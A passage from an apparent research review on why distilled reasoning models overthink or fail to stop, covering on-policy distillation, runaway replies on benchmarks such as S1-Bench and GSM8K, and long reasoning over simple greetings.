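|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 30.5% | 49.2% | 20.3% |
| Predicted from lengthening alone | 22.9% | 21.1% | 56.1% |
| After distillation | 31.1% | 12.7% | 56.2% |

If responses had only grown longer, a quarter of those that stopped with a right answer would have been lost. But the share that stopped with a right answer hardly changed, while about three-quarters of those that stopped with a wrong answer disappeared. These are totals, so some correct responses may have been lost and replaced by new ones as the student got better at solving problems. Either way, the overall drop came from responses that would have ended with a wrong answer.

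The method can favour right answers even though it never checks them. The scores on the stops don't explain this, since they were close to zero for all three students. A further test, which gave the official 0.6B model identical text before and after the 20 training steps, suggests that the selection happens earlier in the trace. After training, the end-of-thinking token was still the most likely next token where the model had originally closed its reasoning, and it still ranked tens of thousands of places down elsewhere. The student responded to a finished-looking trace as it had before, but it produced such traces less often.

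### What the unfinished responses contain

If students can solve problems but not stop, their unfinished responses should contain correct answers. The researchers searched for the correct answer in each response that reached the length limit. They used only problems whose answer had at least three digits and did not appear in the question. To estimate how often a match would occur by chance, they also searched for the answers to other problems.

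For the students that started from short solutions, the correct value appeared in 21% of the 4B's unfinished responses, 30% of the 1.7B's and 24% of the 0.6B's, compared with about 4% or 5% expected by coincidence. The value typically first appeared within about the first fifth of the text, and the student then wrote another 20,000 to 30,000 characters. The student rarely presented any value as its answer. But most unfinished responses never contained the correct value, so failing to stop was often not the only problem.

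The two smaller students that started from the teacher's own solutions did mark answers, an average of 186 per response for the 1.7B and 150 for the 0.6B, but they never finished a response in the tests. The first marked answer came about halfway through. When the 1.7B student had marked a correct answer somewhere, its last marked answer was wrong 44% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the teacher.

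These students are the most extreme case of models that solve a problem but do not stop. On-policy distillation was probably not the main cause, because they were already finishing few responses when it began, after fine-tuning on only 1,524 long solutions. More than half of their responses also ended in repeated lines, so this may be another case of looping in students that saw too few examples.

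The researchers also took the unfinished responses of the official 0.6B model after its 20 steps, added the end-of-thinking token to force the model to stop thinking, and let it write up to 1,024 more tokens. They grouped the results by how often the model had solved the same problem in four attempts before distillation.

| Earlier attempts solved | Unfinished responses | Correct after a forced stop |
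|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 of 4 | 22 | 36.4% |
| 1 or 2 of 4 | 60 | 18.3% |
| None | 206 | 4.9% |

On problems that the model could usually solve, ending the reasoning produced a correct answer in more than a third of cases. The true rate may be higher, because many continuations ran out of tokens before giving an answer. But only 22 responses were to problems of this kind, and more than two-thirds of the unfinished responses were to problems that the model had never solved.

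### Grade-school problems

The GSM8K results, which are mainly in the paper's appendix, are the most relevant to trivial queries. These problems are harder than "2+3" but much easier than the contest problems. The researchers drew 32 responses to each of the 200 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table covers the students that started from short solutions.

| Model | Correct before distillation | Correct after | Unfinished after | Unfinished responses containing the correct value |
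|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 89.9% | 89.6% | 5.9% | 65% |
| 1.7B | 74.7% | 75.7% | 19.0% | 62% |
| 0.6B | 53.6% | 66.7% | 29.1% | 56% |
| Teacher | | 93.7% | 0.9% | 37% |

The last column again covers only problems with suitable answers. Coincidence would account for 3% to 8%.

On these easier problems, most of the students' unfinished responses contained the correct value, compared with 14% on AIME 2026 for the two larger students and 4% for the smallest. Failure to stop therefore explains a larger share of the unfinished responses when the problem is easy, but there are also far fewer of them. The 4B student, which solves about nine in ten of these problems, finished 94% of its responses.

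The 1.7B student that started from the teacher's solutions is a more striking case because it could solve grade-school problems but could not end a response. It marked a correct answer in 74% of its GSM8K responses and ran to the limit in all of them.

Thinking also seems to have helped the students little here. The students distilled in non-thinking mode scored 91.9%, 83.0% and 68.9%, from largest to smallest, slightly better than the thinking students at every size. The two groups had different starting points, so the comparison is not exact.

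### The imitation gap

*Solving Without Stopping* connects these results to the imitation gap, an idea from earlier research on imitation learning. A learner can't reproduce an expert's decisions that depend on information the learner lacks. Suppose a learner driver copies an instructor who brakes after looking in a mirror the learner can't see. The learner may brake about as often as the instructor, but at the wrong moments.

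The argument is that a weak student gets little training in when to stop. The teacher stops at the end of a finished derivation, but a weak student seldom produces one, so it seldom reaches a point where the teacher would stop. The 0.6B student's early stops fit this argument, since they were frequent but almost never followed a correct answer.

One result fits less well. The teacher gave the 0.6B student's stops a median probability of 0.673, although only 4% of them landed on a correct answer. The teacher therefore seems to respond largely to whether the text reads like a conclusion, rather than to whether the derivation is right, much as it accepted the predictable wrong answer about the ice cubes. The evidence better supports the claim that weak students seldom reach the teacher's stopping points than the claim that they can't detect what the teacher detects.

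The argument also barely applies to questions that are easy for the student. A student adding 2 and 3 finishes the derivation within a line or two, so it does reach the point where a good teacher would stop. If it continues, either its teacher also continues at that point or the student has learned poorly what the teacher does there.

### Other ways to lose a stop

Some on-policy students stop ending their responses simply because their teacher uses a different ending token. Many models have two tokens that can end a response, an end-of-document token and an end-of-turn token for conversations. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained students tend to use the end-of-document token, while chat-trained teachers tend to use the end-of-turn token. When the student ended a response correctly, the teacher gave the student's token a low probability, so training made the student less likely to produce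 it. In a 1.7B Qwen3 student, the probability of the usual ending token at the end of a response fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

Treating the two tokens as a single action largely fixed the problem in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma students, but it did not prevent a late return of endless responses in K2-Horizon-7B. The token mismatch can't explain the thinking-mode results in *Solving Without Stopping*, where the teacher gave a high probability to the same end-of-thinking token the student had used. But it does complicate the contrast between modes, because Yang and colleagues' student was also a pretrained Qwen3 model learning from a non-thinking teacher, and it lost its ability to stop.

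Distillation can also lengthen the responses of students that have no thinking phase. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked 16 teacher-student pairs in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* In 15 pairs, the student's responses were 7% to 113% longer at the end of training than before it. The largest increases were in Qwen3 pairs without a thinking phase. The exception was a DeepSeek student whose teacher was a further-trained version of the same model.

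In one of their examples, Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, had to find the hundreds digit of a long but elementary sum, 1 + 12 + 123 + ... + 123456789. Before distillation, it answered correctly in 5,688 tokens. After 201 distillation steps, it found the right digit, 2, then switched to 3, alternated between the two, and reached 16,384 tokens without giving a final answer.

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to repetition instead. In its runs, repeated text earned higher scores than other text, so training reinforced it once it became common. This probably accounts for some of the unfinished responses in *Solving Without Stopping*, but not most. Among the students that started from short solutions, the share of unfinished responses that ended in repeated lines was only 8% for the 4B, 20% for the 1.7B and 28% for the 0.6B.

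Larger models can have this problem too. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that responses from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a student with 35 billion parameters, grew rapidly and were often unfinished.

Students that are poor judges of when to stop should also stop too early, and *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. The teacher was a copy of the student that could see a reference solution. The researchers took 93 wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B in non-thinking mode that were shorter than the teacher's correct ones, removed the endings and let the teacher continue. It reached the correct answer in 34 cases. During ordinary training, the gap between teacher and student in the probability of ending a response grew. The researchers then added a training objective for the choice between stopping and continuing, which reduced early stops, and another that penalises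 repeated text, which reduced endless repetition. With both, the 1.7B student's average accuracy was 4.8 points higher than with ordinary training.

### From contest problems to trivial queries

*Solving Without Stopping* tested one model family, trained entirely on competition mathematics, and its main mechanism depends on the training method. A student that learns by on-policy distillation gets almost no signal to stop when its response runs long. A student fine-tuned on traces, like DeepSeek's, may still learn poorly when to stop, but every complete example it sees ends where the teacher stopped, even if the student would have continued.

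The small Qwen3 models are a closer match. Qwen trained its 0.6B to 14B models first on teachers' outputs and then by on-policy distillation, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Yet the official 0.6B model closed about three-quarters of its responses to competition problems at the start of the experiments in *Solving Without Stopping*. On-policy distillation therefore doesn't always destroy a small student's ability to stop, although Qwen's version may have differed in ways that protected it.

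The filter is also a reason to expect less trouble on easy questions. If it keeps stops that come with right answers, a student should keep most of its stops on questions it nearly always gets right. The 4B student's GSM8K results fit this, as does the fact that DeepSeek's students finish nearly all their replies to S1-Bench.

However, finishing a reply is a weak test of whether a student has learned when to stop. A student that solves "2+3" four times before closing its reasoning counts as having stopped, though it should have stopped after the first. The experiments on lost stops don't show whether it learned that delay from its teacher.

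## Whether students run longer than their own teachers on the same questions

A student that overthinks because it copies its teacher should write about as much as the teacher does on the same question, while one that overthinks because it is bad at stopping should write more. Testing this requires a student with a known teacher, results for both on the same questions, and a fair way to count replies that never end.

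### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 and its six students on S1-Bench. R1 averaged 646 tokens, and the students averaged about a quarter to a third fewer. Across the benchmark's four categories and two languages, there are 48 comparisons between a student and R1, and the student's average is higher in only two. Both involve English questions that ask for an analysis of a sentence, where R1 averaged 529 tokens, the 70B student 536 and the 1.5B student 577.

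Fan and colleagues compared R1 with the 32B student on ordinary mathematics problems and on several kinds of unanswerable question. They made one kind by joining the story from one elementary-school problem to the question from another. In one example, a story about how many cookies Paco ate ends with a question about how many pencils "she" has.

| Questions | R1: tokens | 32B student: tokens | Student relative to R1 |
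|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, complete | 1,226 | 519 | 0.42 |
| Elementary problems with mismatched questions | 1,996 | 921 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K, a number removed | 3,246 | 2,302 | 0.71 |
| MATH-500, complete | 3,200 | 3,246 | 1.01 |
| MATH-500, a premise removed | 7,268 | 9,876 | 1.36 |
| Formulas with undefined variables | 4,757 | 12,911 | 2.71 |

The student writes less than half as much as R1 on complete GSM8K problems and on the mismatched ones. It writes clearly more than R1 only on the 58 incomplete MATH-500 problems and the 50 formulas, where the evidence is weaker because there are fewer questions. The figure 3,246 appears twice, for different models and different questions, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

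These students do not run longer than their teacher on easy questions. But 519 tokens is well below 1,226, so simple copying of the teacher's length doesn't explain the result well. One likely reason for the gap is that the students learned from an earlier checkpoint of R1, and later training may have made R1 wordier. DeepSeek's filtering and its added examples of simpler tasks may also have shortened the students' replies. The students may therefore resemble their training text more closely than they resemble the released R1.

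### Students of the released model

The s1.1 students, which did learn from the released DeepSeek-R1, write more than their teacher. On S1-Bench, even the briefest of the three averages 711 tokens, compared with 646 for R1. In Fan and colleagues' results, the 32B s1.1 student also wrote more than R1 on all four kinds of unanswerable question, from 11% more on the formulas to 68% more on the mismatched problems.

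Two details don't fit the apparent explanation that the students learned imperfectly when to stop. If that were the cause, the smallest student should overrun most, but here the largest does. The excess is also uneven. The 7B student matches R1's length on English sentence analysis and writes less than R1 on three of the four Chinese categories, but it writes 2.7 times as much on English instruction-following. S1-Bench reports that on requests with many acceptable answers, such as naming any four-digit number, reasoning models tend to find a correct answer quickly and then keep considering others.

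The s1.1 training set contained only hard problems, so a student trained on it never saw how R1 handles easy ones. If the student copied how R1 writes on hard problems, it could write more than R1 on easy questions even without a separate fault in how it stops. Copying should therefore lead to equal lengths only on the kinds of questions that the training text covers.

The 14B, 8B and 1.7B Qwen3 models also write slightly less than their teachers on S1-Bench, averaging 583, 658 and 596 tokens. The teachers are the two largest general-purpose models in the family, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and they average 669 and 702 tokens. Qwen's technical report describes the distillation, although S1-Bench lists the small models' training as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

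### Adding back the replies that never end

All of these S1-Bench averages leave out endless thinking. If a share $r$ of a model's replies runs to the length limit $C$ and the rest average $L$ tokens, the full average is

$$(1-r)L + rC$$

The benchmark's appendix gives $r$ for each model. The limit was 10,000 tokens, and each model wrote 2,110 replies.

| Model | Average, finished replies | Endless replies | Average with endless replies |
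|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 646 | 0% | 646 |
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 490 | 2.42% | 720 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B | 455 | 0.76% | 527 |
| DeepSeek student, 8B | 452 | 0.24% | 475 |
| DeepSeek student, 14B | 475 | 0% | 475 |
| DeepSeek student, 32B | 430 | 0% | 430 |
| DeepSeek student, 70B | 454 | 0% | 454 |
| s1.1, 7B | 711 | 2.89% | 980 |
| s1.1, 14B | 840 | 2.23% | 1,044 |
| s1.1, 32B | 998 | 0.43% | 1,037 |

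The 1.5B student now writes more than R1, although its finished replies are a quarter shorter than R1's. The 7B student still writes less than R1. Every badly formatted reply from these two students was endless, so 720 and 527 are their actual averages at this limit, not upper estimates.

The appendix shows that most of the 7B s1.1 student's badly formatted replies did close their reasoning and merely contained more than one end-of-thinking token. The earlier upper estimate of 1,737 tokens treated all the badly formatted replies as endless. Counting only the endless ones at the limit gives an average of 980 tokens, the lowest of the three. The smallest student therefore has the longest average in DeepSeek's family but not in this one.

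Very few runaway replies can reverse a comparison. If a student's finished replies average $L_S$ tokens and its teacher, which always finishes, averages $L_T$, the student's full average is higher when

$$r > \frac{L_T - L_S}{C - L_S}$$

The 1.5B student had 51 endless replies out of 2,110, above its threshold of 35 (1.65%). The threshold falls as the token limit rises. The 7B student had 16 endless replies, and its average would pass R1's at a limit of about 25,700 tokens if none of the 16 ended before then. Whether a student writes more than its teacher can therefore depend on the limit the experimenters set.

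When the software always chooses the most likely token, the 1.5B student's full average is about 1,240 tokens, twice R1's 622. The 7B student's average rises to 641, just above R1's. Nine of the 7B student's 422 replies were endless, and with one fewer its average would have stayed below R1's.

Small size alone doesn't produce many endless replies. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about as large as DeepSeek's smallest student, had four out of 2,110 under ordinary sampling. Counting them raises its average from 596 tokens to 614, still below both of its teachers. The two small students started from different models and were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show which part of Qwen's method kept endless replies rare.

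### Runaways are not just long replies

On S1-Bench, DeepSeek's students write ordinary replies that are shorter than the teacher's, but the smallest models also produce a few that never end. A student that generally stopped a little too late would instead write longer replies across the board.

A rough calculation suggests that the endless replies are not the far end of the ordinary spread. Take the earlier example of a model that stops after each solution round with probability 0.25, and suppose that a round takes about 120 tokens. To reach 10,000 tokens, the model would have to pass up about 80 chances to stop, which has a probability of

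$$0.75^{80} \approx 10^{-10}$$

About one in 41 of the 1.5B student's replies was a runaway. The probability of stopping varies between questions and within a trace, but to produce this many runaways it must fall close to zero in a small share of replies, as it would if the model were stuck in a loop.

Cochran (2026) found a similar split on harder questions. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tested a method for predicting whether a model's answer is correct, and limited each reply to 600 tokens. On 50 GSM8K problems, that limit cut short the reasoning in 13% or 18% of replies from DeepSeek's 7B student (the paper gives both figures) and in none from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model.

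Those overruns don't show that the student writes more than its teacher, because Cochran did not test R1. R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on GSM8K in Fan and colleagues' results, so it might well exceed a 600-token limit more often than the student. The overrun rate is also uncertain. The student scored only 34% in the full run of 1,319 problems. Cochran attributes this to the limit, but cutting off 18% of replies, the rate in the sample of 50, could not cause that many errors. Either the sample understates the overrun rate or another part of the procedure lowered the score.

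Cochran's check with a higher limit, 4,096 tokens, is more informative. On 50 problems from MATH-500, 22 of the student's replies finished in under 750 tokens, while 11 ran past 4,000 and were still unfinished at the limit. The conventional model's longest reply was 1,004 tokens. S1-Bench reports an average of 3,593 tokens for this student on MATH-500, which describes neither the short replies nor the long ones well. The 11 long replies may not all be runaways, since the student may have been making progress on a hard problem in some of them.

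### Two traces that kept checking

In a trace from *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026), a model has to add up the proper divisors of 284 (all its divisors except 284 itself) and then do the same with the total. It finds that the first total is 220 and the second is 284, gives 284 as the answer, then says it will verify each step and begins to factorise 284 again. The paper is about models that close their reasoning and then continue reasoning in the final answer. A count of missing end-of-thinking tokens would not catch this.

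*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which repeated checking used up the whole token limit. Qwen3-8B had to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. It found the key factorisation within a few hundred tokens, then split the problem into cases by sign, derived the same intermediate result repeatedly and confirmed its counts in several ways. It eventually reached the correct total, 117, but the 8,192-token limit cut off its closing statement after "answer is 11", and the scoring program found no answer to mark.

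Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, found the answer in this case but failed to finish. Zeng and colleagues did not run either of its teachers on the problem, so the case does not show whether it did worse than they would have. The problem also comes from the AIME, where long traces are normal even for strong models.

A student's average most clearly exceeds its teacher's on the formulas with undefined variables, but there too a few runaway replies could be responsible. If 16 of the 32B student's 50 replies had run to 30,000 tokens and the other 34 had matched R1's average, the student's average would have been about 12,800, almost exactly what Fan and colleagues observed. In 42% of its replies, the student recognised that information was missing, compared with 6% for R1, so at least 21 of the 50 reached a sensible conclusion.

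### The comparison that is still missing

The excess length of finished replies to trivial queries is better explained by students copying their teachers than by poor stopping. Among the models whose training text included simple tasks, students generally write no more than their teachers, so the excess can't come from stopping later than the teacher does. Replies that never end are better explained by poor stopping or imperfect learning, because R1 produced none on S1-Bench and DeepSeek's students trained on complete traces, which left them no endless replies to copy. Results on contest problems give more support to poor stopping or imperfect learning, since the OpenThinker3 students write more than QwQ-32B even at temperatures that remove most of their loops.

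None of these comparisons pairs a student with the exact model that wrote its traces and also uses a student trained on both easy and hard questions. DeepSeek's students were not paired with the exact model that wrote their traces, and the s1.1 students' training text did not cover easy questions. A test could repeat the s1.1 training with the released R1's replies to a few thousand easy questions added, then give R1 and the student a separate set of easy questions. If the student's finished replies shortened to R1's length, the choice of training problems caused the original excess, but if they stayed longer, the student had failed to learn where R1 stops.

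Such a test would also need to report the median length and the share of unfinished replies, because an average alone can't distinguish general wordiness from a few extremely long replies. Results for each question would show whether students write these very long replies on the same questions where their teacher writes most. If they do so only on those questions, they may be exaggerating something they copied from the teacher, whereas very long replies to questions the teacher answers briefly would point to a problem specific to the student.

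## Why training on mathematics lengthens replies to greetings and simple requests

Distilled models learn mostly from mathematics and code, where a program can usually check the answer. But reasoning models also write long traces before replying to greetings, which have no answer to check, and to simple requests such as naming a four-digit number, for which 9,000 answers are equally good. There is evidence that the habit spreads from hard problems to ordinary requests, and also that part of the training text teaches it for ordinary requests directly.

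### One model before and after 1,000 hard problems

The 7B s1.1 student was made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 1,000 hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also one of the four conventional models used to certify S1-Bench, so *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* reports the model's average reply length, in tokens, on the same questions before and after this training.

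| Type of question | English: before | English: after | Chinese: before | Chinese: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 66 | 1,040 | 51 | 490 |
| Knowledge | 46 | 841 | 47 | 351 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 1,923 | 10 | 1,034 |
| Analysing sentences | 50 | 529 | 37 | 332 |

Replies to every type of query became at least seven times as long after training, although the training set had no questions this easy. The figures exclude replies that never ended, so those don't explain the increase. The habit spread beyond the kind of question in the training set, but not evenly. Replies to instructions were the shortest before training and the longest afterwards, and replies to English instructions grew about 300-fold.

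### Requests with many right answers

Across all 28 reasoning models on S1-Bench, replies to instructions were 82 times as long as the conventional models' replies in English and 50 times as long in Chinese. For the other three question types, the ratios were about 10 to 16.

These ratios make instructions look more unusual than they are, partly because the conventional models' replies to them are so short. Much of the English figure also comes from four models, the three s1.1 students and Light-R1-32B, which each average between 1,900 and 2,250 tokens on English instructions. The other 24 models average about 400, compared with about 580 on English reasoning questions. The table gives average tokens on the English questions for the conventional models and three families of reasoning models.

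| Models | Reasoning | Knowledge | Instructions | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models | 75 | 42 | 8 | 54 |
| DeepSeek's six students | 465 | 570 | 410 | 517 |
| Six Qwen3 models | 803 | 747 | 375 | 596 |
| Three s1.1 students | 996 | 826 | 2,071 | 673 |

DeepSeek's students and the Qwen3 models write less on instructions than on any other type of question. The s1.1 students, which trained only on hard problems, write far more on instructions.

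Among instructions, open-ended requests get the longest replies. When asked for a number that begins with 8 or a sentence containing "have lunch", for example, models keep considering alternatives after finding a valid answer.

The longer replies may come from a check that is useful in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a training example in which the teacher has to find a particular whole number. It finds 12, confirms that 12 satisfies the conditions, then checks whether 12 is the only solution. The problem states that there is only one, which confirms it. If a student is asked for a number that begins with 8 and runs the same check, it will keep finding other solutions. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the s1.1 students have the most trouble with open-ended requests.

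### How much ordinary chat DeepSeek's students saw

DeepSeek's students trained on a broader mix. The shares in the last column follow from the number of examples and their average length.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
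| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General requests make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens. Since the training loss is a sum over tokens, mathematics and code dominate it.

Some of the general examples also contain reasoning, because DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model, to write a trace before its answer. The company wanted these traces to be conversational, use short paragraphs, and begin by considering who the user was and what they needed, including needs they had not mentioned. Some of the long deliberation before simple replies may therefore come from these examples rather than from mathematics.

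The exception was simple greetings such as "hello", whose replies contained no reasoning. If students copy their training text, they should greet the user directly. A DeepSeek student that reasoned at length about "hello" would therefore be evidence against simple copying, and would suggest that the habit from the other examples had overridden the exception.

DeepSeek's advice to users suggests that the exception had an effect. According to DeepSeek's *Update README.md*, a change to the instructions for running its models, the R1 series tends to leave the reasoning block empty on certain queries, which can hurt performance. DeepSeek therefore recommends forcing every response to begin with the marker that opens the reasoning, followed by a line break. An empty block contains two consecutive line breaks, so supplying only one probably makes it less likely.

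If the software in a test on greetings follows the advice to force the opening, it steers the student away from the direct reply it learned, so the resulting trace is weak evidence of what the student would have done by itself. A fair test would greet the same student with and without the forced opening. A later model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, no longer needs the forced opening to start thinking, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts.

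The exception seems to have been narrow. On S1-Bench, DeepSeek's students never left the reasoning block empty, even when asked whether "hello" is English or Japanese. This may partly reflect a forced opening, but it would also fit with DeepSeek omitting the reasoning only for messages that contained no question or request.

On S1-Bench, NVIDIA's Nemotron models skip the reasoning in some replies, 34% for the 49B model and 26% for the 8B. The 49B model's low average of 363 tokens is somewhat misleading because it includes these direct replies. The model seems to have learned to skip some reasoning traces but not to shorten the rest. If its direct replies took about 50 tokens each, its other replies averaged about 520, more than any DeepSeek student's overall average.

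A small amount of further training can lengthen replies to instructions again. The Light-R1 developers fine-tuned DeepSeek's 7B and 32B students on about 3,000 more examples. The resulting models' replies were 42% and 56% longer than the original students' for English instructions, but only 1% and 10% longer for Chinese ones.

The final stage of reinforcement learning gave the released DeepSeek-R1 another incentive to reason at length in chat. DeepSeek added general requests in the last 400 steps of that stage. It judged helpfulness only from the text after the reasoning, and gave a separate reward for using the reasoning format. The model was therefore rewarded for including a trace, and the helpfulness score did not penalise a long one. This may help explain why it writes more than its students (711 tokens against 410 on English instructions), which learned from an earlier checkpoint.

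### Thinking with thinking switched off

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a thinking style crossing into a mode meant for direct answers. They studied on-policy distillation with two copies of the same model, one as teacher and one as student. The student answered mathematics problems with thinking switched off, and the teacher scored the student's tokens with thinking switched on. The teacher could also see a reference solution, and the usual explanation for the method's success was that this solution helped the teacher guide the student.

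To test that explanation, they varied what the teacher saw and whether it was in thinking mode. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three sets of contest problems, with the student's thinking switched off:

| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Thinking teacher, correct reference solution | 33.1% |
| Thinking teacher, solution to a different problem | 33.2% |
| Thinking teacher, no solution | 44.6% |
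| Non-thinking teacher, any of the three | 19.1% to 20.4% |

Using a teacher in thinking mode made a large difference, but the correct solution gave no advantage. The students had learned to think in the part of the response meant for the answer. They reasoned in the first person, reached a result, wrote an end-of-thinking token, then wrote a clean solution. The token closed nothing, because the software had already inserted an empty reasoning block.

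Among Qwen3 students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, these stray tokens appeared in up to 69.9% of responses after training with a thinking teacher, and up to 6.7% with a non-thinking teacher. The original models produced none, and neither did models trained by reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems. The leak therefore came mainly from learning from a teacher in thinking mode, since training on mathematics was not enough to cause it. Responses also became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, close to the length of the original models' responses with thinking on.

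A thinking teacher assigns probabilities to the student's answer as though it were part of a reasoning trace, so training makes the student more likely to write doubts, checks and eventually an end-of-thinking token. Starting the response with an empty reasoning block doesn't prevent this, because the student learns to write this way after the block.

This extra text more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy in the best case, so it was not overthinking. The experiment shows that switching thinking off does not reliably stop a student from deliberating once it has learned the style. But Adhinarta and colleagues tested only mathematics in this experiment, so it does not show that the students would deliberate over a greeting. S1-Bench is better evidence that the style carries over to other subjects, because it found that training on hard problems lengthened replies to simple instructions.

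### Few measurements of greetings

Pu and colleagues included greetings among the seven kinds of conversational question in DUMB500, whereas S1-Bench has none. They found that wordier models scored lower on conversation and writing, but this is weak evidence about greetings, partly because the marks GPT-4o gave depended on conciseness.

The comparison also covers only 13 models, eight conventional and five reasoning, including three distilled from DeepSeek. Any other difference between the two types of model could produce the same correlation. Pu and colleagues had trouble separating the answers from the rest of the output, although the scores stayed consistent whether they took text from early in the output, late or both. They plot one average per model for each group of questions, so the plot doesn't show a token count for greetings alone.

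Most of the evidence on greetings is anecdotal. In the best-known case, the developer Simon Willison ran the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning model on a laptop and typed "hi" (*Saying “hi” to Microsoft’s Phi-4-reasoning*, 2025). The model wrote 56 sentences of reasoning before a one-line greeting. The reasoning included repeated drafts of the greeting and repeated discussion of whether it needed a disclaimer of the kind used for medical or legal topics. There was no result to verify, so the model checked its reply against rules instead.

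The software Willison used had added a long system prompt, an instruction that the user doesn't normally see. It told the model to go through a cycle of analysis, reassessment, reflection and backtracking before every answer, so the model was partly following instructions. Willison suggests that the prompt may have caused the long response. But the prompt had no rule about disclaimers, and the model probably learned to add those in training. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Phi 4 responds to a simple "Hi" with 56 thoughts*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft confirmed the overthinking and called it a problem on simple tasks but intentional on complex ones.

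Willison gave the same message to Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, which wrote about 70 words of reasoning in ten sentences. It noted that "hi" was a greeting and planned a friendly reply, without drafting it repeatedly. With thinking switched off, it replied immediately. One response from each model is weak evidence of how either usually behaves, but the difference is consistent with the wide variation between model families on S1-Bench.

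Models other than reasoning models also give long replies to small messages. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested 76 assistants on 304 prompts that need only a short reply. Sixty of the prompts, such as "ok", "thanks" or random keystrokes, contain little or no information. The researchers compared each response with a minimal one, such as "You're welcome.", and found that the typical excess length varied about tenfold between models.

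They count only the text the user sees, so their results don't measure reasoning traces. They do suggest that training on human or model preferences for longer answers is another source of length. Such training could add some padding to a student's final reply, but it can't explain most of the excess on S1-Bench, where conventional models average 42 tokens.

Developers have begun to treat long thinking as a risk in their smallest models. The Qwen team's model card for the 0.8-billion-parameter version, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, says that thinking is off by default. It repeats the 2B card's warning about thinking loops and advises users to watch the output as it arrives so that they can interrupt it. In the card's example of thinking mode, the task is to type "I love Qwen3.5" backwards, and the limit is 81,920 tokens. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, turning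 thinking on lowers the 0.8B model's score from 52.1 to 44.0 but raises the 2B model's from 61.2 to 78.6.

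## Whether the repeated checking helps, and whether the student knows it has finished

A long reply to a trivial query would make sense if the later text corrected mistakes in the earlier text. If it doesn't, the student may keep writing because it has no internal signal that its answer is right, and so no basis for stopping. If the student has such a signal and still continues, it must have learned to do so for some other reason.

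### What the extra rounds contain

*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* used DeepSeek-V3 to mark each point in a trace where the model stated the correct answer, and counted the text up to each point as a solution round. Extra rounds explain most of the difference in length between reasoning models, but even the first round took far more tokens than a conventional model's whole reply. Reasoning models therefore use excess tokens on trivial queries both in first reaching the answer and in repeatedly returning to it.

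This method can't show whether the checks corrected anything, because it covers only traces that ended with the right answer, and any mistake the model fixed before its first correct statement falls inside the first round. Some rounds also involve little checking. In the worked example that the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3, a trace solving *x* + 3 = 8 has four rounds, and in the last one the model only considers whether the problem could have been worded differently and then restates the answer.

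The researchers also cut each trace into 15 equal segments and compared each segment with the most similar one before it. The similarity rose towards the end of the trace for all four types of question. Part of that rise is automatic, because each later segment is compared with more earlier ones and so is more likely to have a close match.

*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to sort whole traces from DeepSeek's 32B student into three groups: traces that repeatedly verified something already correct (self-doubt), traces that were too long for other reasons, and traces of reasonable length. Qwen labelled more than 80% of the traces as overthinking on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 92% on GSM8K-Zero, a variant of GSM8K designed to expose redundant reasoning.

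Self-doubt was common only on the hardest test, MATH-500, where it appeared in 62% of traces, compared with 13.5% on GSM8K-Zero and 5.9% on GSM8K. Repeated verification therefore accounted for only a minority of the overthinking on the easier problems. This seems to conflict with the S1-Bench result, but the two studies count different things. A slow first round or a single recap adds tokens but doesn't count as self-doubt, whereas S1-Bench counts the recap as another round. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may misread some traces.

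They attribute self-doubt to excessive deference to the user. To counter it, they told the models to check first whether any information was missing and, if not, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On GSM8K-Zero, the 32B student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 89.6% and its average length fell from 613 tokens to 495. This suggests that much of the original reasoning was harmful, but the prompt combined two instructions, and neither tests deference directly. On ordinary GSM8K, the same prompt tripled the rate of self-doubt, to 17.2%, with almost no change in length or accuracy.

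### When a check is worth making

Suppose a student's first answer is wrong with probability $e$. Further checking turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $c$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $h$. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = e\,c - (1-e)\,h$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{h} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

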